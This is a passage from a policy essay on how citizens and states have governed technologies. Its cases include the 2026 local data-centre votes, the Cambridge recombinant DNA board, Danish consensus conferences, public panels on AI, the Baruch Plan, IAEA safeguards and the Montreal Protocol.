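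This mainly gives citizens the power to delay projects. Environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of four and a half years, according to the White House office that oversees them. The Breakthrough Institute, which favours faster building, found that agencies won about 80 percent of the cases that reached appeals courts between 2013 and 2022, but these cases ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency finished its review. A developer may give up before then. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for most statements, and in 2025 the Supreme Court, in a case about a Utah railway, told judges to defer more to agencies.

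All three routes are open to everyone, but organised groups use them most. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001 and found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. This may be partly because companies know more about what a rule will cost them. The legal scholar Margaret Kwoka found that businesses make most of the information requests at several agencies, including the FDA. Environmental groups have done better with impact statements, where a good lawyer helps more than a large membership.

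The number of public comments an agency receives counts for little, and people can fake it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Broadband companies had paid for millions of them in support of the repeal, and one college student had submitted 7.7 million against it.

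### The data-centre votes of 2026

These procedures give people little influence over frontier AI, because no federal agency has a general power to make rules for it. The White House accord is a voluntary agreement, so nobody had a right to comment on a draft. Most data centres stand on private land, so they often don't need a federal impact statement. But they usually need local permission, and many American towns allow petitions.

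The first US referendum against data centres appears to have been in Port Washington, Wisconsin, according to *A ragtag Wisconsin group leads America’s first anti-data center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026). In April, 66 percent of voters there chose to require a public vote before the city could create large tax-subsidy districts. Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium, and opponents in Ohio failed to qualify a statewide ban on data centres using more than 25 megawatts for the ballot, which required 413,487 signatures. Opponents in both states then turned to local campaigns. In Wilmington, Ohio, they needed only 1,122 signatures to force a vote on rezoning land for a $6 billion project.

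On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, gives the count by Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks elections. Voters favoured limits in 40 of the 41:

| What voters did | Measures | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Banned data centres completely | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Banned some, usually large ones | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
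| Imposed a six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Set zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Required a public vote on large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Required financial guarantees from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Ohio |
| Passed non-binding statements of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
| Refused to rezone land | 4 | Ohio |
| Refused other land or terms for a project | 2 | Nevada, Ohio |
| Rejected non-binding statements of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |

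The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a new review requirement.

Voters passed 27 measures against data centres and defeated 13 in favour of them. Nine of the 40 had no legal force. Other trackers give different totals, but none disputes that opponents of data centres won. Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that found 44 restrictions approved, while Mother Jones counted nearly 40 measures in all.

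The result looks like a counterexample to Gerber. Mother Jones quotes a campaign group's claim that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. The group was on the winning side and may not be neutral, but the spending did not block these measures. Perhaps advertising has less effect in a small town, where people know the site and have already made up their minds. The 41 places were also not a random sample, because petitions succeed where opposition is strong.

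National polls show that the opposition went well beyond those places. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports an NBC exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. In the same poll, 76 percent said they would oppose a new data centre in their own community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) likewise found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, though not their most important issue. People who thought AI did more harm than good were more likely to oppose a data centre nearby.

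The votes are poor evidence of what voters think about AI. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey in which people explained in their own words why they opposed data centres. The environment came up most, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life at 15 percent. Only 13 percent mentioned distrust of AI or the industry, and 10 percent utility bills.

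### What a local vote can reach

A town can control how its land is used and limit a project by the electricity or water it needs, but a vote may come too late. In Trenton, Ohio, about 80 percent of voters approved a ban on data centres above 25 megawatts. The developer Prologis had held a zoning certificate since December 2025 and was already building a data centre planned for 250 megawatts. It says it has spent $42.3 million. WCPO's *Prologis sues Trenton over voter-approved data center restrictions* (2026) reports that the company sued the city nine days after the vote and kept building. Prologis argues that it has vested rights, under the principle that a government may not withdraw permission after an owner has relied on it. This is the kind of entrenchment Collingridge described, and Prologis is asking the courts to protect it.

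Some opponents of data centres never get as far as a vote. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* lists several failed petitions. In Independence, Missouri, a judge ruled that the city's charter did not allow a referendum on tax breaks for a data centre. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed the ordinance that petitioners had challenged, and the mayor pointed out that the council could pass it again at its next meeting. Hill County, Texas, dropped its one-year ban a week after a developer sued, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center developers begin suing local jurisdictions behind bans and moratoriums*.

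Older local procedures can sometimes achieve more than a ballot. Neighbours of a proposed $12 billion data centre in Kansas City, Kansas, filed protest petitions, so under local rules the rezoning needed a supermajority. HPPR's *Lawsuit delays $12 billion Kansas City, Kansas, data center after community concerns* (2025) reports that half of the project then failed on a vote of 7 to 3. The other half no longer needed a supermajority after eight people withdrew their signatures.

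A company that loses in one town can build in another. An analyst quoted in CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) expected developers to do so, and American data-centre capacity under construction grew by 48 percent between December 2025 and June 2026. The National Law Review (2026) adds that local limits could raise rents at existing data centres, because they would face fewer new competitors. If enough places refuse, computing power will become scarcer and more expensive, which might slow AI development somewhat. But a limit on a data centre's power doesn't require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a company can train the same model in another state or country.

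The votes may have more effect by influencing the politicians and companies that watched them. Two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres use. That promise is also about bills and land, and does not cover how OpenAI trains or releases its models.

A statewide initiative could go further. In 2018 Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, collected about 629,000 signatures for a California measure on data privacy. Technology companies disliked the measure and knew that the legislature would find it very hard to amend once voters had passed it. The legislature quickly passed its own privacy law, and Mactaggart withdrew the measure. Californians could use the same threat to demand safety tests or audits for AI models, though Congress could override the resulting law.

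## How have lay citizens taken part in decisions about science?

Some governments have asked a few residents to study a scientific question for weeks or months and then advise officials, rather than holding a town-wide yes-or-no vote. The best-known American example began in 1976 with a dispute about gene splicing at Harvard, a year after scientists had agreed on their own safety rules.

### Asilomar, 1975

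In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it inside bacteria. They hoped to use this recombinant DNA to make drugs such as insulin, but some feared that a harmless gut bacterium might pick up a gene for cancer or for resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues published a letter asking scientists to hold off on the riskiest experiments. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, the riskiest experiments were those that gave bacteria new kinds of resistance or linked the genes of animal viruses to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy.

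The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. Most were scientists, joined by some company and government representatives and 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*).

The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference says that most of the work should go ahead, with containment matched to the estimated risk. For experiments with minimal risk, lab coats and a ban on eating in the laboratory were enough. High-risk work needed air locks, showers and filtered exhaust. The participants thought biological barriers (bacteria too fragile to survive outside the laboratory) were even more important. They deferred a few kinds of experiment, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous organisms, and asked scientists to follow these proposals until governments wrote their own codes.

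In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based on this scheme. They ranked laboratories from P1, the least secure, to P4. The guidelines applied only to NIH-funded research, so companies could ignore them. Park and Thacher (1977) complain in *Dealing With Experts* that most of the panel that wrote the guidelines already used the new techniques or planned to.

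### The Cambridge review board

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, one of the most densely populated cities in the country. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025) recounts that the university announced a public meeting about it in a classified newspaper notice that did not mention recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory, and in June 1976 a local weekly put the story on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called hearings. The city council then voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and asked for a review board.

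The city manager, James Sullivan, picked the members and explained why in a City of Cambridge memo (1976). He did not want a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, because the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the controversy had begun with a disagreement among scientists and he doubted he could find any without a settled opinion.

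Cramer's *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel* lists the people Sullivan appointed: the city's health commissioner, an infectious disease doctor, a public health nurse, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a structural engineer, a businessman and former mayor, another former councillor, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who worked on social and environmental policy at Tufts University. None of them did gene research, but they were not a random sample of Cambridge residents. The commissioner soon gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest, and the former mayor, Daniel Hayes, took over as chairman.

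The board met twice a week that autumn and heard 75 hours of testimony from NIH officials, leading biologists, laboratory technicians and critics of the research. It could hire consultants and ask Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for laboratory plans. It also had experts debate one another in public. Krimsky later wrote that many safety claims rested on analogies and assumptions rather than data, and that some members doubted whether test results obtained under ideal conditions would hold in a working laboratory.

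In January 1977 the board recommended allowing P3 research under stricter rules than the NIH's. Vellucci proposed a total ban but lost, and on 7 February the council adopted the board's rules 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) required P3 laboratories to use specially weakened bacteria, test new organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and check whether any were living in the workers' intestines. It also banned the most hazardous experiments.

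| | Asilomar and the NIH guidelines | Cambridge board and ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | About 150 people, mostly scientists | Eight voting residents, none of them gene researchers |
| Main question | How can the research continue safely? | Could the research harm people in the city? |
| Who had to comply | Researchers with NIH funding | Anyone doing recombinant DNA experiments in Cambridge |
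| Who checked | A committee inside each institution | The same committees, each with a community member whom the city approved, plus a city committee that visited laboratories |
| Penalty | Loss of NIH funding | $200 a day and possible closure |

Dalton reports in *DNA, Eventually* that George Wald and Matthew Meselson, two Harvard scientists who disagreed about the research, both praised the board's work. Meselson's one reservation was that its rules for P3 laboratories would have been safe enough for P4 experiments. Hayes replied that weakened bacteria were an extra precaution that placed little burden on researchers, and that the idea came from a University of Michigan study. So the board had listened to several groups of experts and chosen one of the more cautious proposals rather than inventing a safety measure of its own.

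Some researchers considered the city's rules more burdensome than Hayes did. The MIT biologist David Baltimore, who had helped to organise the original pause, complained that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. The extra caution was probably unnecessary, though nobody could have been sure of that in 1977. The feared epidemics never came, and the NIH began relaxing its own guidelines in 1978.

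### What the ordinance did for industry

In 1980 Biogen, a young biotechnology company based in Switzerland, asked to open a laboratory in Cambridge. Its inquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. Biogen then helped the city write a new version for commercial production. The council passed it 8–1 in 1981, with Vellucci voting against. Companies had to pay part of the cost of enforcement, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*. Biogen accepted inspections and fees but did not want the city to reconsider its permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site.

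Scheffler found internal documents in which Biogen explained why it chose Cambridge. Its scientific advisers wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and an executive preferred Cambridge to neighbouring cities because there "the battle [...] has been fought". A rival, the Genetics Institute, met resistance elsewhere before moving to Cambridge in 1982. Officials in Somerville, which had no rules, refused it a permit, and hundreds of residents turned out to question its plans in Boston.

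The rules also helped companies borrow. In MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), Scheffler explains that investors will pay for an exciting discovery, but a banker lending for a building wants to know that it will still have its permits and sewer access in ten years. By 2024, ninety communities around Boston had passed similar rules, often at the industry's request.

Cambridge became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, and WGBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, likewise argue that the country's strictest biosafety ordinance unexpectedly created a business-friendly environment. The hearings and ordinance plausibly explain why firms chose Cambridge over Somerville, but they are a weaker explanation of why the industry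 grew at all. The San Francisco area, which also had great universities, became just as important even though its early companies, including Genentech, looked for towns that would leave them alone. Cambridge's growth does refute the prediction that strict local rules would drive the industry out.

The ordinance depended on an active committee, and Cambridge's had almost stopped functioning before Biogen arrived. *The Cambridge Model* (Lipson, 2003) describes how the revived committee worked two decades later. Applicants for a permit presented their floor plans, organisms and waste contracts at a monthly meeting, and inspectors then visited the laboratory. Boston had almost the same ordinance but let its committee lapse, so when Boston University proposed a laboratory for research on biological weapons defence in the early 2000s, residents had no standing body through which to question it.

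### Embryo research in Britain

Britain gave lay people a permanent role in regulating embryo research. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born there in 1978, and the technique left doctors with spare embryos that scientists wanted to study. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 under the philosopher Mary Warnock. It included a leading embryologist, Anne McLaren, and several doctors, but also lawyers, social workers and a theologian. As in Cambridge, officials chose respected people.

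The committee's 1984 report proposed that researchers should need a licence, and that keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation should be a crime. A line of cells called the primitive streak appears at about that time, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins, so some members saw this point as the start of an individual. Warnock admitted that other limits were defensible, but she thought the law needed a number that anyone could check. Three members dissented because they opposed all research on embryos, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

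The compromise nearly failed. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a private member's bill that would have banned embryo research, but its opponents used up the available time, so it never became law. Scientists campaigned to explain their work, and medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority with lay members to show that the Warnock scheme could work. Parliament passed the scheme into law in 1990.

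The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority opened the next year. Doctors and embryo researchers may not chair it, and the 1990 Act required them to make up at least a third, but less than half, of the other members. Lay members therefore have a majority, but they serve alongside specialists who can explain the science. The authority can refuse to license a clinic or laboratory, which gives its members more power than the Cambridge board had, since the city council could have ignored that board's advice.

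An American advisory board had also suggested a 14-day limit, in 1979. The government disbanded the board the next year, and Congress never passed a law like Britain's.

### Danish consensus conferences

The Danish Board of Technology, a public body that advised parliament, held consensus conferences, which required much less time from citizens. It ran more than 20 between 1987 and 2011, according to Participedia. Members of parliament could ask for one several months before they had to debate a technology. To prepare, the Board appointed experts and interested groups to oversee the process, wrote background material and paid the citizens' costs, according to *Consensus Conferences*.

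A panel had 12 to 16 lay members (Perko, 2025). They spent two weekends learning about the subject and deciding what to ask, then questioned experts and politicians at a public conference. Afterwards they wrote a report that all of them could accept, rather than taking a majority vote.

Parliament did not have to follow these reports, but sometimes it did. Richard Sclove, an American who has promoted the method, credits early conferences with helping to keep genetically modified animals out of a government research programme and to limit the irradiation of food to dry spices. It is hard to know how often parliament would have made the same decision without them. The conferences were most likely to influence parliament when they took place shortly before a vote.

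### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress relied on experts instead. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members, under a board with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. The office's staff consulted panels of specialists and interested groups, then set out the options without recommending one. In 1983 the office reported that there was little scientific evidence for lie detectors, although employers outside the federal government used them more than a million times a year. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them.

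Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 after promising to cut spending, and they wanted to start with Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year. Some members thought its reports took too long, and some conservatives had distrusted it since the 1980s, when it criticised President Reagan's plans for missile defence. It closed in 1995, after publishing about 750 reports. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it.

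The Danish Board lost its public funding in 2011, when a new government was looking for savings, and continued as a private foundation. In both countries the advice cost little, but its main users were legislators who could manage without it, and no company or voter lost anything obvious when it stopped. The British embryo authority, by contrast, survived the government's 2010 plan to abolish it and give its work to other regulators. Clinics still needed licences and patients objected, and in 2013 the government decided to keep it.

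### "GM Nation?"

In the summer of 2003 Britain held a national debate, called "GM Nation?", on whether farmers should grow genetically modified crops. Anyone could take part. There were more than 600 local meetings, and about 37,000 people returned a questionnaire. More than half of them said they never wanted to see the crops grown in Britain. The organisers suspected that such meetings attract people with strong opinions, so they also recruited 77 people to discuss the subject in small groups. These people started out less hostile. As they learned more, they became more worried about the risks but also more willing to accept that there could be some benefits.

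In March 2004 the government announced that it would judge each crop separately. It relied mainly on field trials of the crops' effects on wildlife, whose results came out after the public debate had ended. It refused permission for modified beet and oilseed rape and approved one kind of maize with conditions. The developer withdrew the maize within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

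Opponents got most of what they wanted, but the debate did little to bring this about. British supermarkets had begun removing genetically modified ingredients years earlier because customers were avoiding them. The government had never said what it would do if the public said no. Choosing participants at random would have made the debate harder to dismiss as a gathering of activists, but ministers would have been just as free to ignore it.

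### Can experts police themselves?

The historians Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser think scientists have never been able to govern a powerful technology alone. In *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, they argue that the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which people remember as a success for self-policing, was only a small part of a longer process in which residents of Cambridge and several other cities questioned the research rules and often added to them. They draw three lessons for AI: self-policing is not enough, oversight must include people outside the research community, and reviews must recur as the technology changes.

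Their claim is about what an industry needs to keep the public's trust, and the Cambridge case supports it well. It is harder to show that expert rules failed to keep anyone safe, since the NIH guidelines alone would probably have been adequate. The experts' clearest failure was that their guidelines did not apply to companies. The Cambridge board asked the federal government to close that gap, but Congress never did.

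The essay also uses the lie detector as an example of a technology that escaped democratic control, which is only partly right because Congress limited its use in 1988. Experts had been right about the lie detector for decades but could not stop employers from using it by themselves. That is a good reason to involve a legislature, but it is little evidence for or against lay panels.

Sceptics reply that lay people do not know enough to judge technical questions. At the time, a member of the NIH's advisory committee worried that if non-scientists could question one field, scientists would open themselves up "to all kinds of things". Krimsky thought the Cambridge board showed that lay people could judge such questions, and the praise from both Wald and Meselson suggests he was right. But the board had unusual advantages. Park and Thacher point out that it could hear well-informed scientists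 on both sides, and that the city manager had chosen members who were independent of the universities. A panel that hears only from a technology's developers may repeat what they say.

The other objection, that panels have no power, is often true, but a panel's power depends on who receives its advice. The Cambridge board advised a council that had already stopped the research and could close a laboratory. Danish panels advised a parliament that was about to vote. The results of "GM Nation?" went to ministers who had promised only to take them into account.

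### Panels on AI

In 2023 Anthropic and a non-profit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", a list of principles for a chatbot's behaviour. Participants could propose principles and vote on other people's. About half of the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own. The company trained a small experimental model on the public's list and found that it was about as capable as a model trained on the company's list and showed less social bias. Anthropic had not promised to use the results, but it later added a principle on accessibility for people with disabilities to the constitution of its Claude models.

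Later exercises have differed mainly in who took part and who asked the question:

| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | Who had to follow the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans, roughly representative | Proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot | Nobody |
| Belgian government, 2024 | 60 residents, chosen by lot | Met over three weekends and advised on European AI policy | Nobody |
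| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in many countries | Ranked possible answers to contentious requests | Nobody, though OpenAI changed some of its rules for models |
| Stanford University with several AI companies, 2025 | Members of the public in the United States and India | Discussed how far AI agents should act on their own | Nobody |

In their consultations, the companies asked how a product should behave. None asked whether a company should train a more dangerous model or what tests it must pass first, which would have been closer to the question in Cambridge. Such consultations can still improve a product, as market research does, and a company may learn from them that its staff have unusual opinions. But the company chooses the question and can ignore any answer it dislikes.

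Some 2026 proposals would give outsiders more power. Representative Jayapal's charter would put a public-interest advocate on the board of every AI company, and Thomas's version of a FINRA for AI would have a majority of independent governors. Both resemble the British embryo authority more than a citizens' panel, because the members would serve for years and could learn the subject. A smaller step would be to follow the Cambridge ordinance, which put a community member on each laboratory's safety committee and let the city approve the choice. The White House accord already calls for an independent board committee on safety at each company, so a law could require that committee to include someone approved by a public body.

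A panel on frontier AI would also need access to confidential information. The Cambridge board could ask for a nearby laboratory's plans, but the important evidence about a new AI model is held by the company that made it. Without a legal right to see that evidence, and staff who can interpret it, a panel would have to trust the developer's account.

It would probably have to be national, too. Cambridge could regulate gene splicing because the laboratories and the people at risk were in the same city. Even so, Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who guided the board's rules through the council, did not think the city could stop the research. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes her as saying that if scientists could not do it in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

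## When have states agreed to govern a technology together?

When a country regulates a technology, the work can move to a neighboring country, much as Councillor Ackermann saw in Cambridge. No government above the countries can pass a law for all of them, so each has to decide for itself whether an agreement is worth joining. Sometimes they have agreed easily. Historian Elisabeth Röhrlich's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* traces international technology regulation back to 1865, when European governments founded the International Telegraph Union in Paris.

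### Telegraphs and airliners

In the early 1850s, clerks at the border wrote out many telegrams and handed them to clerks from the next country, who sent them on using different equipment and different rates. Neighbouring states signed treaties to fix this, and in May 1865 twenty European states agreed on a single convention. It made Morse code the standard for international lines, simplified the charges and gave everyone the right to send telegrams abroad, though a government could still stop a message it considered dangerous.

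The convention needed no inspectors because a country that went back to its own code would have cut its merchants off from the network. Each new member also made the network more useful to the others. Britain stayed out at first because private companies ran its telegraphs, and it joined in 1871, after the government bought out the companies.

Fifty-two states signed the Convention on International Civil Aviation in Chicago in December 1944, and it benefits its members in a similar way. They recognise one another's pilot licences and aircraft certificates, provided these meet minimum standards now set by the International Civil Aviation Organization. An airline can therefore fly abroad without having its aircraft certified again in every country. A government that neglects the standards puts its airlines' access to other countries at risk. Since 1992, for example, the United States has assessed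 foreign regulators, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add American routes.

The Chicago conference could not agree on routes and fares, so pairs of governments had to settle them later. The United States, which had most of the world's transport aircraft, wanted open competition, while Britain wanted an international authority to share out the traffic. States had found it even harder to agree on bombers. In 1932 France proposed putting heavy bombers under the League of Nations, but the disarmament conference that discussed the idea failed. The chance of agreement therefore seems to depend less on the technology than on what states are trying to agree about. A country gains nothing by abandoning a common standard, but it gains a great deal by secretly keeping its bombers while its neighbours give theirs up.

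### The Baruch Plan

The atomic bomb posed the same problem as the bomber, but it frightened people enough that governments considered drastic answers. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology* how proposals that would normally have sounded naive became American policy within months of Hiroshima. Many people expected the next major war to wipe out whole cities, and the last one had destroyed their faith in ordinary diplomacy.

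In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, the US government's chief organiser of wartime science, proposed that countries first share basic science, then accept inspections, and that the United States finally convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes had been more hawkish, but he adopted a version of the plan after finding that the bomb did not help him negotiate with the Soviet Union. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

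The most detailed American plan came in March 1946 from a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with advisers led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. They thought inspection alone would fail, because a plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, and an inspector would have to prove that nobody was diverting any. They proposed that an international authority own all the uranium and run every dangerous plant. Any country running such a plant itself would then be breaking the rules, whatever it claimed to be making. The authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would have them all if the system collapsed. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the plan relied on openness and American-Soviet cooperation rather than on immediate punishment.

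President Harry Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch changed it before telling the commission on 14 June 1946, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," according to Williams (2005). Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied with his own plan.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
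|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the technology | An international authority owns the uranium and the dangerous plants | The authority runs the dangerous plants, but private companies may mine and refine | Each state, with two UN committees to share information and watch compliance |
| First step | Set up the authority | Survey every country's raw materials | Ban the bomb |
| American bombs | Handed over in stages | Given up after the controls are working | Destroyed within three months |
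| Violations | Other countries get early warning | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto in the Security Council | Each state punishes its own offenders, and the veto stays |

Henry Wallace, the American Secretary of Commerce, saw why the Soviet Union would object. He wrote that the Soviets could bargain with two pieces of information the Americans lacked, how far Soviet research had got and how much uranium the Soviets had. Baruch was asking them to reveal both at the start, after which the United States could walk away having given up very little. In December ten members of the commission voted for the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

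*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* summarises a 2025 report by Boudreaux and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, which concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They infer that an AI agreement which locks in one country's lead will not look fair to its rivals. That is surely right, but we cannot conclude from the events of 1946 that a fairer plan would have succeeded. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin fully committed to building a bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in his country. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

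Many Americans did not want an agreement either. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. Bush and his colleague James Conant had warned in 1944 that another country could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

Zaidi and Dafoe also identify an obstacle that better diplomacy could not have removed. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have told it where Soviet factories and bases were. Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose a state values a world in which neither side has the bomb at 3, an arms race at 1, and being the only side with the bomb at 4. Without inspections it is tempted to cheat, since 4 is more than 3. Now suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability *p*,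 and the other side then builds a bomb too. Cheating is worth

$$4(1-p) + 1p = 4 - 3p$$

which is less than 3 once *p* is above one in three. But if the inspections reveal secrets whose loss costs the state more than 2, it will prefer the arms race, even if the inspections work perfectly. Making them more intrusive improves the odds of catching a cheat and also increases the cost of being inspected.

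According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by the middle of 1946 the American government had lost hope in the negotiations and continued them mainly for propaganda, as did the Soviet Union. A radical plan therefore had a chance for less than a year. Even then, much of the support was shallow. Some officials backed international control only while it seemed to require no sacrifice, and the scientists who believed in it spent much of 1946 fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme.

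### The atomic agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

President Eisenhower proposed a more modest body in December 1953, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Its job was to help countries use nuclear technology for electricity and medicine, and to check that they did not divert it to weapons. Röhrlich points out that the proposal had other purposes, such as making nuclear technology respectable and drawing attention away from bombs. She also notes that states chose controls they could all accept rather than the most foolproof ones. At first the inspectors could check only what a country had agreed to show them, usually as a condition of buying a reactor or fuel.

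In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent this. The five countries that had already tested a bomb could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith about disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return, they kept the right to civil nuclear technology and gained some assurance that their neighbours would not build a bomb.

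The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty locked in the lead of five countries, yet nearly every other country eventually signed it. This appears to contradict the lesson that Boudreaux and colleagues draw from the Baruch Plan, but they argue that the treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, so that both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had been behind in 1946, but the treaty protected its lead. Countries without the bomb were harder to persuade. West Germany did not ratify the treaty until 1975, and Japan not until 1976.

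Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The treaty only partly explains the low number, because American and Soviet promises to defend their allies also gave those allies less reason to build a bomb.

### How inspectors check nuclear material

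The IAEA's system of checks, which it calls safeguards, works much like a financial audit:

1. The government declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of the plants that handle it.
2. Each plant measures what arrives, what leaves and what it has in stock, and the government reports the figures.
3. Inspectors visit to compare the books with the material. They count fuel rods, weigh containers and send samples to a laboratory.
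4. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record anyone moving material.
5. If inspectors cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council.

The central calculation finds the material unaccounted for (MUF):

$$\text{MUF} = (B + I - O) - E$$

*B* is the stock at the beginning of the period, *I* is what came in, *O* is what went out and *E* is the stock at the end. If a store starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550. If inspectors find 548, 2 kilograms are missing. The IAEA assumes a country might make a bomb from 8 kilograms, so a small error in a store like this is not alarming by itself.

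Accounting works less well in very large plants. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, 80 kilograms could go missing without anyone knowing for certain. That is enough for ten bombs, so the agency also needs seals and cameras.

The larger weakness was that inspectors checked only what a government had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. In 1997 the IAEA's members agreed on an additional protocol that lets inspectors visit undeclared sites and test dust for traces of uranium and plutonium. Each country has to accept the protocol separately, and some still have not.

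### The Montreal Protocol

Governments did better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Refrigerators and spray cans used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and in 1974 two chemists warned that these would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. Every country would benefit from a thicker ozone layer whether or not it joined, so each had a reason to leave the cuts to others.

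Two things reduced this temptation. First, substitutes were becoming available. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said in 1986 that it would accept international limits, and it stood to sell the replacements. Second, members could not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later stopped exporting to them as well. Once most large markets had joined, a country that stayed out lost customers and suppliers. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that the trade restrictions made the ozone problem resemble the telegraph problem, in which a country wants to join because the others have.

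The third feature was financial help for developing countries. They had ten extra years to comply, but India and China still objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the members created a fund to pay for the changeover, and China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Every country eventually ratified it. Members could also tighten the existing cuts by a vote that bound all of them, so the treaty kept up with new evidence. By the 2010s members had phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covered.

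Governments report their own production and trade of CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China. China then closed illegal factories, and emissions fell. CFCs were an unusually favourable case because they were a small part of the world economy and gave no country a military advantage.

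### International bodies and talks on AI

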